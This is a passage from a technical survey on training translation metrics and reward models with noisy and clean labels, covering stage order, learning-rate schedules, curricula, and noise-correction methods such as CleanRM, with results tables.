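*MetricX-24* includes no clean-only baseline, so it doesn't show whether the DA stage helps. Juraska and colleagues trained one on MQM ratings alone for the 12-billion-parameter MetricX-25. The table gives accuracy on WMT 2024 ratings, averaged over three language pairs for MQM and nine for ESA. System accuracy here gives partial credit when the human ranking of two systems is uncertain.

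| Training data | MQM, segment | MQM, system | ESA, segment | ESA, system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA only | 57.80 | 86.79 | 54.72 | 87.65 |
| MQM only | 59.96 | 84.68 | 54.20 | 86.45 |
| DA and MQM mixed, one stage | 59.93 | 84.92 | 54.91 | 87.80 |
| DA, then MQM | 60.80 | 85.89 | 55.00 | 85.74 |
| DA, then DA and MQM mixed | 61.05 | 85.80 | 55.14 | 87.08 |

Starting with DA ratings raised segment accuracy on the MQM test by 0.8 points and system accuracy by 1.2. Most of this gain came from Japanese–Chinese, where segment accuracy rose by 1.5 points and system accuracy by 3.7. Segment accuracy rose by 0.7 points for English–German and 0.3 for English–Spanish. The earlier MQM data contain no Japanese–Chinese, so the broad first stage seems to help most where clean labels are missing.

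These are single runs, and the team chose checkpoints using the same MQM ratings on which they report results. The MetricX-24 team treated differences of up to 0.4 points in segment accuracy and nearly 3 points in system accuracy as normal variation. By that standard, only the Japanese–Chinese gain is clear on both measures.

ORCA did not include a one-stage mixture as a control. On the MQM test, the mixture did no better than MQM ratings alone, so the DA ratings helped there only when the model trained on them first. However, each stage of the two-stage schedule lasts up to 10,000 steps, so the two-stage models may have trained for longer, which could explain their better results.

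Training on DA ratings alone gave the best system accuracy on the MQM test, but the advantage came entirely from English–Spanish. Noisy labels do less harm in ranking systems than in judging single translations, because averaging over many segments cancels random errors.

The ESA results are better evidence of forgetting than the Czech figures, since experts gave the ratings and the team did not use them to choose checkpoints. Following the DA stage with MQM ratings alone lowered system accuracy from 87.65 to 85.74, while keeping DA ratings in the mixture gave 87.08. Segment accuracy did not fall, so switching entirely to MQM ratings seems to have made the model worse at ranking systems but not at judging single translations.

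### The learning rate at the switch

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. A high rate in the clean stage lets a few labels change the model substantially, but it can also overwrite what the model learned from the noisy labels. Developers therefore usually lower the rate at the switch, though by very different amounts.

| Evaluator | Peak rate, noisy stage | Peak rate, clean stage | Clean rate as a share of noisy rate |
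|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's preference models (2022) | 0.1 × pretraining rate | 0.01 × pretraining rate | 10% |
| MetricX-24 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 20% |
| MetricX-25 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 20% |
| XCOMET (main network) | 0.00000183 | 0.000001 | 55% |
| PEAR | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 100% |

ORCA falls in the middle of this range, at 40%. The learning rates themselves cannot be compared across models, because they depend on the optimiser and the network. The papers on the four translation metrics do not test other ratios, so the range of ratios reflects habit as much as evidence.

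Comparing peak rates also exaggerates the drop in learning rate between the DA and MQM stages. After the first 2,000 steps, MetricX-24's rate falls with the inverse square root of the step number, which would take it to about 0.00035 by the end of the DA stage. The MQM stage then starts at 0.0002, a little over half of that. MetricX-25 uses a cosine decay, which usually ends close to zero, so its rate probably rises at the switch.

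The sum of the learning rates over all steps roughly measures a stage's influence. MetricX-24's MQM stage has half as many steps as its DA stage and a fifth of the learning rate, and in both stages the rate begins to decay after an eighth of the steps. By this measure, the MQM stage therefore has a tenth of the DA stage's influence. It still lowered segment accuracy on Czech by two points, because no later updates correct the last ones.

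Two results from language-model training suggest that the learning rate should not be very low when training switches from noisy to clean labels. *Zamba* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose final training stage mixed 40% higher-quality data with 60% replayed data. For that stage, raising the learning rate back to its maximum and letting it decay again worked better than continuing at the low rate where pretraining had ended. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that models with 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if they had been pretrained at a constant rate than if the rate had decayed, even though decay generally gives a lower loss before fine-tuning. If this holds for evaluators, the noisy-label stage should end before the learning rate decays.

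### When good data meet a low learning rate

Studies of pretraining have examined the link between data order and learning rate much more closely. Their models learn to predict text, and "quality" refers to documents rather than labels, so the results are only a guide for training evaluators.

Developers lower the learning rate during training because smaller steps average out the random differences between batches. When the data are in random order, a low final rate works well. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found that a linear decay to zero beat the other schedules they tried, provided the peak rate was well chosen.

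Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from low to high quality. At a constant learning rate, sorting gave a clearly lower loss on high-quality text than shuffling. With a decaying rate, most of this advantage disappeared. An update equals the learning rate times the gradient, so if the rate is near zero by the end of training, the best documents, which come last, get almost no weight.

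They found two remedies, which are to end at about a third of the peak learning rate instead of near zero, or to keep the rate constant and average the weights of the last six checkpoints. Averaging reduces noise without shrinking the updates. Sorted data with averaging scored 50.95 over eight benchmarks, compared with 50.56 for shuffled data and 50.34 for sorted data under the best standard decay. Averaging did not help shuffled data, which scored 49.94 with it. These differences are small, but averaging would be easy to try in the clean stage of training an evaluator.

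Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, offer a way to find the best position for good data. After training, they run the finished model on every batch it trained on, in the original order, and plot the loss:

$$L_{\text{re}}(t) = L(B_t;\, \theta_T),$$

where $B_t$ is the batch from step $t$ and $\theta_T$ are the final weights. A low point on this curve marks a period from which the model has retained more.

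A test of the idea used ten 610-million-parameter models, each given the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of training. The learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps. The best position for the code was at the curve's lowest point, before the learning rate dropped, even though the ordinary training loss kept falling afterwards. When the learning rate instead decayed linearly to zero, the curve's lowest point came shortly before the end of training.

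The shape of the curve follows largely from AdamW, the usual optimiser, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The final weights are then a weighted sum of all updates, in which update $i$ has the weight

$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1-\eta_j\lambda),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is now the strength of the shrinking, called weight decay. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.001 throughout, an update made 1,000 steps before the end keeps about 37% of its original weight. If the rate drops to a hundredth, each new update counts for a hundredth as much, and the older ones almost stop fading. Bergsma and colleagues multiply a power of $c_i$ by a power of the fraction of training completed, because early updates also lose their effect as the rest of the model changes.

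They use this to explain a result from Llama 3, Meta's 2024 family of models. Adding mathematics problems at the end of training helped the 8-billion-parameter model but not the 405-billion-parameter one. The larger model was trained on the problems for about three updates, while the learning rate fell to zero. It may also have had less to learn from them.

Weight decay should do little to shrink an evaluator's earlier updates. At a learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.01, both common in fine-tuning, each step shrinks them by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of 0.0000002, or only 0.2% over 10,000 steps. An update's contribution to the final model then depends almost entirely on the learning rate at the step that made it. Forgetting has to come from later updates that move the same weights in another direction, which is why replay can prevent it.

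Replay and the learning rate also interact. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs that add a fixed amount of mathematical text to the last part of training on web text. If this text makes up a share $\alpha$ of all tokens in that part, and a share $\gamma$ of each batch once it appears, it must enter at

$$\tau = T\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\right).$$

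With $\alpha$ at 10%, pure mathematics fills the last 10% of the steps, while a half-and-half mixture fills the last 20%. When the learning rate decayed throughout, the mixture gave a lower final loss on mathematics, because the model saw more of the mathematics while the rate was still high. At a constant rate, pure mathematics at the end was best. In both cases, loss on the web text rose as the final stage became purer, so replaying web text protected earlier learning.

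In all 19 comparisons, the best results came from keeping the learning rate high after mathematics was added and lowering it only over the last 10% to 40% of the period with mathematics. This beat both a constant rate and a decay that began as soon as mathematics was added. When the share of mathematics rose gradually instead of jumping, the best decay took up about half as large a fraction of that period. The number of decay steps was about the same, because the gradual version needs twice as long to use the same amount of mathematics.

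A smaller experiment in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues' findings. It tested more curated data in the last 10% of pretraining, which worked best when the learning rate stayed constant until then and decayed over that same 10%. With a cosine schedule, the curated data slightly lowered the score. But the learning rate in these runs fell only to a tenth of its peak, compared with a three-hundredth in Luo and colleagues' standard runs, so it was still reasonably high when the model trained on the curated data.

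Most two-stage evaluators avoid the worst of this problem by restarting the learning-rate schedule for the clean stage. A single long decay across both stages would give the expert labels the smallest updates. Developers who restart the schedule must still choose when to begin the decay within the clean stage. MetricX-24 begins it after 1,000 of its 8,000 steps. Waiting until the last 40% would mean holding the rate at 0.0002 for 4,800 steps, and none of the translation metrics was trained this way. However, the pretraining runs used each mathematical text at most once, while a small clean set may need many passes, and a high rate over repeated examples makes memorisation more likely.

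### Choosing a checkpoint and stopping

Training in stages also requires choosing which checkpoint to carry into the next stage. *MetricX-24* selects checkpoints in both stages by their accuracy on MQM ratings for three language pairs. Segment accuracy makes up three quarters of the selection score and system accuracy one quarter, because system accuracy varies more between checkpoints. Using clean ratings to decide when to stop the noisy stage avoids the problems that systematic noise causes for early stopping.

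This rule cannot detect forgetting in language pairs outside the validation set, which covers only three. It could select a checkpoint that had lost all ability to evaluate Czech. The team noticed the forgetting only because they also tested on DA ratings in eight language pairs, where accuracy fell soon after the MQM stage began. Because the fall came so early, stopping that stage a little sooner would not have prevented much of the loss. Noisy labels can therefore help detect forgetting, even if they are too unreliable for choosing the final model.

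The best evaluator at the end of the noisy stage may not be the best starting point for the clean stage. ORCA's first stage produced a poor evaluator, but it still seemed to help once training on human ratings followed. Similarly, models pretrained without learning-rate decay looked worse until they were fine-tuned. A more reliable test is to save several checkpoints from the noisy stage, run the clean stage from each, and compare the results. The clean stage is usually short, so this takes little extra training.

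In its controlled experiments, *PEAR* trained models for up to five passes and used MQM ratings from 2023 to decide when to stop. For the final models, it added those ratings to the training data and trained for a single pass. Average agreement with the 2024 ratings rose from 69.6 to 70.1 for the smaller model and from 69.8 to 70.2 for the larger one. The change in the number of passes may have contributed, but the gain fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that clean labels are often more useful for training than for validation.

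## Whether noisy or clean data should come first

Most of the schedules described so far end on the most reliable labels, but some researchers train evaluators in what looks like the opposite order. They start with pairs whose labels are almost certainly right and leave the doubtful ones for later.

### The arguments for each order

The last updates have an advantage because no later ones correct them. If the final stage is long enough, the evaluator fits that stage's labels, whatever it learned before. In the earlier example of systematic noise, an evaluator that finishes on the noisy labels learns to prefer the worse answer when it is longer and better laid out, even if it began with perfect labels. If the clean labels come last, they can correct this preference, provided they include enough pairs of this kind.

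Training on broad noisy data can also prepare a model to learn from a small clean set. In *WorldPM*, for example, training on forum votes prepared the model to learn from 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs. If the small set came first, training on the noisy data might erase most of what the model learned from it. In ORCA, that order would put 1,960 human-rated answers before up to 240,000 model-rated examples.

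The argument for putting clean data first is that a model that already judges well can detect wrong labels. If it scores the better answer 3 points above the worse one, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.05 for a correct label and 3.05 for a reversed one, so a developer can find suspect pairs by their high loss. A model that starts on noisy labels may instead learn their errors, and the wrong labels would then have a low loss. Early mistakes can also be hard to undo. In Askell and colleagues' symbol-ranking task, pretraining on a badly scrambled order was worse than no pretraining, although ORCA's poor first stage did no visible harm.

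But a clean start does not by itself make an evaluator resist later errors. If $d$ is the score of the labelled winner minus that of the labelled loser, the strength with which a pair pulls on the scores is

$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial d}\right| = 1-\sigma(d).$$

For the model above, this is 0.047 when the label is correct ($d = 3$) and 0.95 when it is reversed ($d = -3$), so one wrong label has as much effect as 20 correct ones. If 10% of the labels in a later stage are wrong, their combined effect is 0.095, against 0.043 for the correct 90%, and the score difference shrinks from 3 to 2.2, where the two effects balance. Wrong labels have a larger effect as the model improves, so training that starts with clean labels needs some way to limit the influence of the labels that follow.

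Vedernikov, Kumar and colleagues (2025) include such a limit in *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis*. They train classifiers to rate how engaged students look on video. A language model that can read images answers 15 yes-or-no questions about each clip, and training starts with the clips on which it agrees with the human label. The second stage adds the other clips with softened labels, which spread some probability to neighbouring engagement levels. On one dataset, this beat the previous best results in three of six settings, by at most 1.21 points. The language model matched only 45% of the four-level human labels in a separate test, so many good labels probably end up in the second stage.

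### Hard pairs that are also noisy pairs

In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the order of training data for reward models that learn from preference pairs labelled by a language model. They first showed that harder pairs tend to have noisier labels. They used a dataset of summaries in which annotators had rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 9. Llama-3.3-70B labelled 500 pairs at each of four confidence levels, and it agreed with the annotators less often when the annotators were less confident.

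Their method creates pairs of known difficulty instead of measuring the difficulty of existing ones. It has four stages, each with a quarter of the prompts:

| Stage | Expected winner | Expected loser | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberately good answer | Deliberately bad answer | The instructions |
| 2 | Ordinary answer | Deliberately bad answer | The instructions |
| 3 | Deliberately good answer | Ordinary answer | The instructions |
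| 4 | Ordinary answer | Ordinary answer | Llama-3.3-70B |

The early labels contain some errors. When GPT-4o checked pairs from stages 2 and 3, it picked the expected loser in 11–15% of those written by a 2-billion-parameter model and in 1–3% of those written by a 32-billion-parameter one.

To test the effect of order, Lin and colleagues trained reward models on the same four sets in different sequences and used each reward model to train a policy. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the model the policy started from. The table gives each policy's win rate in percent, averaged over harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation.

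| Order of stages | Gemma, 2B | Llama, 8B | Qwen, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 91 | 93 | 96 |
| Shuffled | 84 | 86 | 90 |
| Hard to easy | 79 | 81 | 89 |

Starting with the hard, noisy pairs gave the worst result at every size. This may not count against the noisy-to-clean schedule, because the kind of pair changes along with the label quality. The easy-to-hard order ends on two ordinary answers, which is the comparison a reward model has to make during reinforcement learning. The reverse order ends on deliberately good and bad answers, which a model can often tell apart by a crude cue such as rudeness. The easy-to-hard order may therefore do better than the reverse because it ends on the most relevant pairs, whatever the quality of their labels.

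Another comparison in the paper supports this reading. It uses only ordinary pairs, all labelled by Llama-3.3-70B, and compares training without a curriculum to training on pairs sorted by the gap between their two scores, largest first. When the scores came from the reward model being trained, sorting raised the win rate by an average of 2.9 points over the three sizes and three tasks. When they came from a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain was 1.1 points, and sorting lowered the win rate on harmlessness and helpfulness for the two larger models. Both gains are much smaller than the difference of roughly 7 points between the easy-to-hard and shuffled stages. Standard deviations over five runs were between 1 and 4 points, so some of the individual differences could be due to chance.

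The learning rate could also explain part of the effect. If it falls linearly to zero over four equal stages, the stages receive 44%, 31%, 19% and 6% of the total learning rate. An easy-to-hard order puts the noisiest pairs last, where they have very little influence, while the reverse order gives them the most. The same decay wastes good data placed last, but here it protects the model from noisy labels.

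Reward models still seem to learn something from the noisy pairs that they don't learn from the easy ones. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained only on deliberately good and bad answers agreed with human labels 73% of the time, averaged over the three tasks. Agreement was 76% when the model was trained only on ordinary pairs and 82% when it was trained on all four stages. Lin and colleagues do not report agreement for the shuffled and reversed orders, so the evidence on order comes only from policies.

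### Two reward models that screen each other's data

*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) combines an easy-to-hard order with a filter in a method called Collaborative Reward Modeling. A reward model that selects its own training pairs tends to keep labels that match its own predictions, including wrong ones, so the method trains two reward models that select data for each other.

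The method trains two models and keeps only one at the end. Before each pass through the data, it ranks all pairs by the margin between the labelled winner's score and the loser's, widest first. Within each batch, each model picks the 70–80% of pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on them.

They trained 3-billion-parameter models on HH-RLHF with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped at random, and tested them on RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in percent.

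| Method | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 66.53 | 65.78 | 64.42 |
| Easy-to-hard order, no filter | 73.72 | 72.62 | 71.50 |
| One model filters its own data | 71.24 | 70.39 | 67.56 |
| Two models filter for each other, no ordering | 75.06 | 74.11 | 72.25 |
| Full method | 77.63 | 76.19 | 74.36 |

The first two rows come close to isolating the effect of order, because both describe a single model trained on all the pairs. Sorting the pairs added 7.2 points with no labels flipped, 6.8 with 20% flipped and 7.1 with 40% flipped. The gain stayed about the same as more labels were flipped, whereas it should have grown if sorting helped mainly by postponing wrong labels. Most of the gain must therefore come from something else about the order, perhaps the progression in difficulty. The experiments did not include a run with the hardest pairs first.

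Filtering helped slightly more than sorting, and their gains overlap. With no labels flipped, filtering alone added 8.5 points and sorting alone added 7.2, but the two together added 11.1. Zhang and colleagues argue that without a shared start on easy examples, noisy labels influence the two models' early choices, and the models can then pass errors to each other. Removing the ordering lowered scores by 2.1 to 2.6 points, which fits this explanation. A second model alone isn't enough, since an ensemble of two independently trained reward models scored only 68.79%.

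The benefit also depends on which test is used. With 40% of labels flipped, the full method beat the ordinary reward model by 9.9 points on RewardBench but by only 1.1 points on HH-RLHF's own test pairs.

Sorting may leave many wrong labels at the end of each pass. In a separate check with 40% of labels flipped, 83% of the pairs in the highest-loss 40% had flipped labels. If the margin is negative whenever the model prefers the labelled loser, ranking by margin is the same as ranking by loss, so these pairs come last. A filter that drops 30% of each batch could remove at most 30 of the 83 wrong labels in every 100 of these pairs, so at least 53 of the remaining 70, about three quarters, would still be wrong. The good results suggest that this does limited harm, perhaps because random flips push the model in different directions and the next pass starts with easy pairs again.

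### Clear-cut pairs, then verified hard pairs

Easy pairs can also have the less reliable labels if a developer pays for better labels on the hard pairs. Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) did this in *VA-Judger* for a generative judge that compares short videos with sound.

The first stage uses 4,390 pairs of videos. The two videos in each pair come from different generators, one usually much better than the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the reasoning and verdict for each pair. In a pilot with 200 such pairs, it agreed with people 80% of the time. The two videos in a hard pair come from the same generator and the same prompt. In a second pilot, Gemini agreed with people on only 60% of these pairs.

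People therefore labelled all 9,146 hard pairs and noted which aspects, such as audio quality, had decided each choice. Gemini wrote judgements for these pairs too, but the team kept only the 4,436 in which Gemini chose the same winner as the person and scored it higher on every aspect the person had named. This filter probably favours the easier of the hard pairs, because Gemini gets those right. The final stage, reinforcement learning, corrects for this by using the human labels on 9,136 hard pairs. Half of the reward depends on the verdict and half on the scores for the aspects people named.

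*VA-Judger* trains its judge by moving from easy to hard pairs and from noisy to clean labels at the same time. The trained judge was 68.4% accurate on 1,150 test pairs, compared with 57.8% for the model it started from when that model also reasoned before answering.

| Test pairs | Starting model | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut | 63.3% | 76.3% |
| Hard, from familiar generators | 54.8% | 66.0% |
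| From unfamiliar generators | 55.0% | 63.4% |

Huang and colleagues don't report any run in which they shuffled, reversed or left out stages. The improvement could therefore come entirely from the human labels, the structured reasoning or the reinforcement learning, rather than from the order of the stages.

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests each stage of a "curriculum-style" training method for a generative judge, but the stages differ in their training objective, so the results may have little to do with label order. The judge first learns by imitation to apply a written scoring guide. It then trains on pairs of judgements, one sound and one swayed by something irrelevant, such as the order or length of the answers. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching compatible verdicts when it scores answers separately and when it compares them directly.

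The full method agreed with human labels on 76.8% of one test set. Agreement fell to 74.1% without the first stage, 75.7% without the second and 74.5% without the third, which suggests that each stage contributes. But Yang and colleagues never change the order of the stages, and the stages are not designed to use increasingly accurate labels, so the results do not show whether noisy or clean labels should come first.

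### Whether the two approaches conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from confusing difficulty with label quality. *VA-Judger* shows that an easy-to-hard order can still finish on the best labels. The other easy-first methods also limit the influence of doubtful labels, through softened labels in the engagement study and the filter in Collaborative Reward Modeling. Easy-first methods also usually treat a large part of the training set as reliable, whereas a noisy-to-clean schedule has only a small clean set.

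*Curriculum-RLAIF* is the real exception because it ends training on its hardest pairs, unfiltered, and this order still worked best. A fairly strong model produced those labels, and they were presumably mostly right, so the result does not show that finishing on labels as poor as Quora votes would be safe.

*Difficulty Is Not Enough*, by Jiang, Han and colleagues, warns of this risk for fine-tuning in general. A measure of difficulty cannot distinguish a useful hard example from a wrong one, so sorting by difficulty may fill the end of training with noise. They propose scoring each example by dividing its difficulty by its usefulness, which they estimate from how far it moves the training data towards the target data. But noisy examples are difficult and not useful, so they get high scores and still come last unless a developer removes them. The method makes the order less strict by drawing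 each batch at random from a window that gradually widens to cover all the remaining data.

One study compared three orders of the same mathematics data when fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model. The average score over seven tests was 53.8 with shuffled data, 52.8 with easy examples first and 55.2 with the study's own order. Sorting by difficulty alone was slightly worse than shuffling, but three questions from two short mathematics contests account for the whole difference. In a second experiment, which continued the pretraining of an 8-billion-parameter model, sorting by difficulty did slightly better than shuffling, at 32.3 against 31.7. Neither experiment trained an evaluator or added label errors on purpose.

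Counting the MetricX-25 comparison of mixed and staged training, five comparisons change the training order but keep the data largely the same.

| Comparison | Orders tested | Result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, four stages | Easy first, shuffled stages, hard first | Easy first wins by about 7 points over shuffled | Type of pair changes between stages |
| Lin and colleagues, ordinary pairs | Easy first, no curriculum | Easy first gains 1–3 points on average | Noise and difficulty change together |
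| Zhang and colleagues, no filter | Easy first, ordinary training | Easy first gains about 7 points | Noise and difficulty change together |
| MetricX-25 | DA ratings first, DA and MQM mixed | DA first gains 0.9 points in segment accuracy | Staged training may have lasted longer |
| Jiang and colleagues, fine-tuning | Easy first, shuffled, difficulty and usefulness | Easy first loses 1 point to shuffled | Small tests, no measure of noise |

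The four-stage experiment comes closest to testing noisy-first, clean-first and shuffled training on an evaluator, but it cannot separate the effect of noise from that of difficulty. Of the five, only MetricX-25 orders labels by source, as a noisy-to-clean schedule does, and it has no run that starts with the cleaner MQM ratings.

A direct test would take fairly little compute. Researchers could randomly split one well-labelled preference dataset in half, so that both halves are equally difficult, and corrupt the labels in one. They could then train on the corrupted half first, train on it last, or shuffle the two together. Each run should use the same number of steps and a constant learning rate, so that a label's position alone doesn't change its weight. Some of the errors should depend on a feature such as length, because random flips alone would understate the difference between the orders.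 Repeating the test with a much smaller clean set would show whether the best order changes when clean labels are scarce.

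## Filtering and correcting noisy labels with a small clean set

A developer with a few thousand reliable labels can use them to find errors in a larger set, rather than saving them for the end of training. The developer can then discard the bad labels, reverse them or give them less weight, and train on the repaired set in one stage. This is the main alternative to a noisy-to-clean schedule.

### Estimating an error rate for each response

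Pan and colleagues built CleanRM on their formula for the loss under noisy labels. It works on single responses that someone has marked good or bad. Products constantly collect such feedback as likes and clicks, whereas few users stop to compare two answers. Each response $x$ has two error rates: $\mu(x)$ is the chance that it is marked bad if it is good, and $\nu(x)$ is the chance that it is marked good if it is bad. Both rates vary by response. Almost everyone will mark a reply as bad if it books a meeting for 2 PM when the user asked for 10 AM, but people disagree much more about whether an upset user needs practical help or sympathy.

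If the rates are known, a recorded label $r$ (1 for good, 0 for bad) converts into an estimate of the true one:

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

With $\mu = 0.3$ and $\nu = 0.1$, a recorded 1 becomes 1.5 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.17. Neither is a possible label, but the corrected values average to the true label. A good response is recorded as 1 in 70% of cases and as 0 in the other 30%, so its corrected values average $0.7 \times 1.5 - 0.3 \times 0.17 \approx 1$. For a bad response, the average is 0.

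In practice nobody knows the rates, so CleanRM trains a small network to estimate them from the text, using the clean labels as a guide. It does this by optimal transport, a way of finding the cheapest matching between two collections of points. One collection holds the noisy responses with their converted labels, and the other holds the clean responses with their verified labels $r^*$. Matching noisy response $i$ to clean response $j$ costs

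$$C_{ij} = \ell(\hat r_i, r^*_j) + \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is a language model's internal representation of the text and $\ell$ measures how far apart the two labels are. A match is cheap if the responses are similar and their labels agree. The network adjusts its rates to make the best overall matching cheaper. Without the second term, the method could match a reply about chemistry to one about poetry just because their labels agreed.

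The theory gives this step limited support, partly because different error rates can fit the same data. Suppose experts mark 80% of a group of similar responses as good, while the noisy data mark only 60% as good. Rates of $\mu = 0.25$ and $\nu = 0$ would explain this gap exactly, but so would $\mu = 0.275$ and $\nu = 0.1$. The proof that the method finds the true rates assumes, in effect, that the matching treats truly good and truly bad responses correctly and separately. The proof also concerns averages over many marks, but each response in the data has only one. Correcting a single recorded 1 always gives 1 or more, and correcting a single 0 gives 0 or less, so if $\ell$ is a squared error, the label part of the cost is lowest when both rates are zero. The paper rescales the costs within each batch, which changes this calculation, but its theory does not explain why the estimates come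 out well.

### The corrected loss

The reward model then trains on the noisy labels with a loss that uses the estimated rates. Let $\ell_1$ be the ordinary loss if the response is good and $\ell_0$ the loss if it is bad. CleanRM replaces them with

$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0 - \nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives a response a probability of 0.8 of being good. The ordinary losses are $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$ for a good mark and $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ for a bad one. With the same rates as before, the corrected losses are

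$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{0.9 \times 0.22 - 0.3 \times 1.61}{0.6} = -0.47, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{0.7 \times 1.61 - 0.1 \times 0.22}{0.6} = 1.84.$$

If the response is truly good, the average corrected loss is $0.7 \times (-0.47) + 0.3 \times 1.84 = 0.22$, the same as with a clean label. If it is truly bad, the average is 1.61, which also matches the clean-label loss. Without the correction, the average loss on a good response with noisy labels would be 0.64.

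Rough estimates can still help. If good responses of this kind actually get a bad mark 50% of the time and the network estimates 30%, the average loss is 0.69. This is above the correct value of 0.22, but closer to it than the 0.92 that uncorrected training would give.

The correction can also deal with some systematic noise. Suppose annotators give a good mark to 60% of long, well-laid-out wrong answers and to 90% of right answers that look the same. An ordinary reward model would learn to give the wrong answers a probability of 0.6. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\nu = 0.6$, the conversion formula turns 60% into $(0.6-0.6)/0.3 = 0$ and 90% into $(0.9-0.6)/0.3 = 1$. But $\mu + \nu$ must be less than 1, so good responses must still be more likely than bad ones to get a good mark. The earlier pairs, whose labels flip 60% of the time in either direction, break this condition because their rates add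 up to 1.2.

Removing the bias also amplifies the effect of every mark, including the wrong ones. In the worked example, the gap between the two losses grows from 1.39 to 2.31, so each mark affects the model 1.67 times as strongly. For the well-laid-out answers, the factor is 3.3. The loss for a good mark also has no lower limit when $\mu$ is above zero, because $\ell_0$ grows without bound as the model becomes more certain that the response is good. A model that memorises its training labels can therefore keep lowering its loss while its judgement gets worse. CleanRM uses early stopping, which should limit this.

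### Results, and two missing baselines

Pan and colleagues tested the method on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful answers. They turned each dataset's ratings into good and bad labels, kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest. The chance of a flip depended on the response's score from a reward model trained on the original labels. They left the test labels unchanged.

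The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the test labels that the predictions explain. Always predicting the average label scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0. TrainRef, the strongest competing method, also uses the clean labels, unlike SelectiveRM, which *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* introduced a few months earlier.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
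|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on noisy labels | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM with an older corrected loss | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Separate rates for each response matter most. Using a single rate for the whole dataset loses 46% of the improvement on HelpSteer, 60% on UltraFeedback and 75% on PKU-SafeRLHF. However, the simulation suits this design because a model's score determined the flips, so a network built on a similar model should predict them fairly easily. Real errors also depend on things not in the text, such as annotator fatigue.

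CleanRM's large improvement over ordinary training on HelpSteer is partly due to the dataset. The reported errors imply that about 90% of its test labels fall in one class. If the training labels are similar, flipping a tenth of the majority labels adds nine false minority labels for every ten real ones, which would explain why ordinary training did worse than guessing the average. CleanRM's gains over TrainRef are 0.052, 0.013 and 0.032, but the table doesn't include the spread over repeated runs. Several rivals beat CleanRM on mean absolute error on every dataset, but that measure rewards confident predictions of 0 or 1, so it is a poor guide to how well a model's predictions reflect uncertainty.

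The paper compares CleanRM with more than 20 methods, but not with a clean-only baseline or with plain fine-tuning on the noisy labels and then the clean ones. Both would be easy to run. Based on the dataset sizes in the SelectiveRM paper, 5% is roughly 1,400 clean labels for HelpSteer, 4,900 for UltraFeedback and 5,900 for PKU-SafeRLHF. ORCA beat its own noisy stages with fewer than 2,000 human-rated answers. CleanRM also starts from an existing reward model and adds only a small network on top, so a few thousand clean labels might be enough to train it well. In Zhu's experiments on text classification, elaborate methods barely beat noisy-then-clean fine-tuning. CleanRM's results show that correcting the noise works better than ignoring it, but without these baselines they don't show that correction is the best use of the clean labels.

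The omission is more frustrating because, in another experiment on UltraFeedback, $R^2$ stayed above 0.47 with only a fifth of the clean set, or 1% of the data, and a noise rate of 20%. A correction method might need far fewer clean labels than a clean final stage does, which would be an advantage. Training clean-only and noisy-then-clean models at each clean-set size would show whether it does. A developer could also combine the two uses by training on corrected labels first and finishing on the same clean set that guided the correction.

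The team then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two policies by reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that another language model judged safe.

| Policy | Test | Ordinary training | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench | 66.5 | 74.9 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | FFT | 28.7 | 44.3 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | DAN | 59.5 | 67.8 | 75.0 |
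| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 52.2 | 66.7 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | FFT | 39.9 | 55.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DAN | 46.3 | 54.0 | 57.5 |

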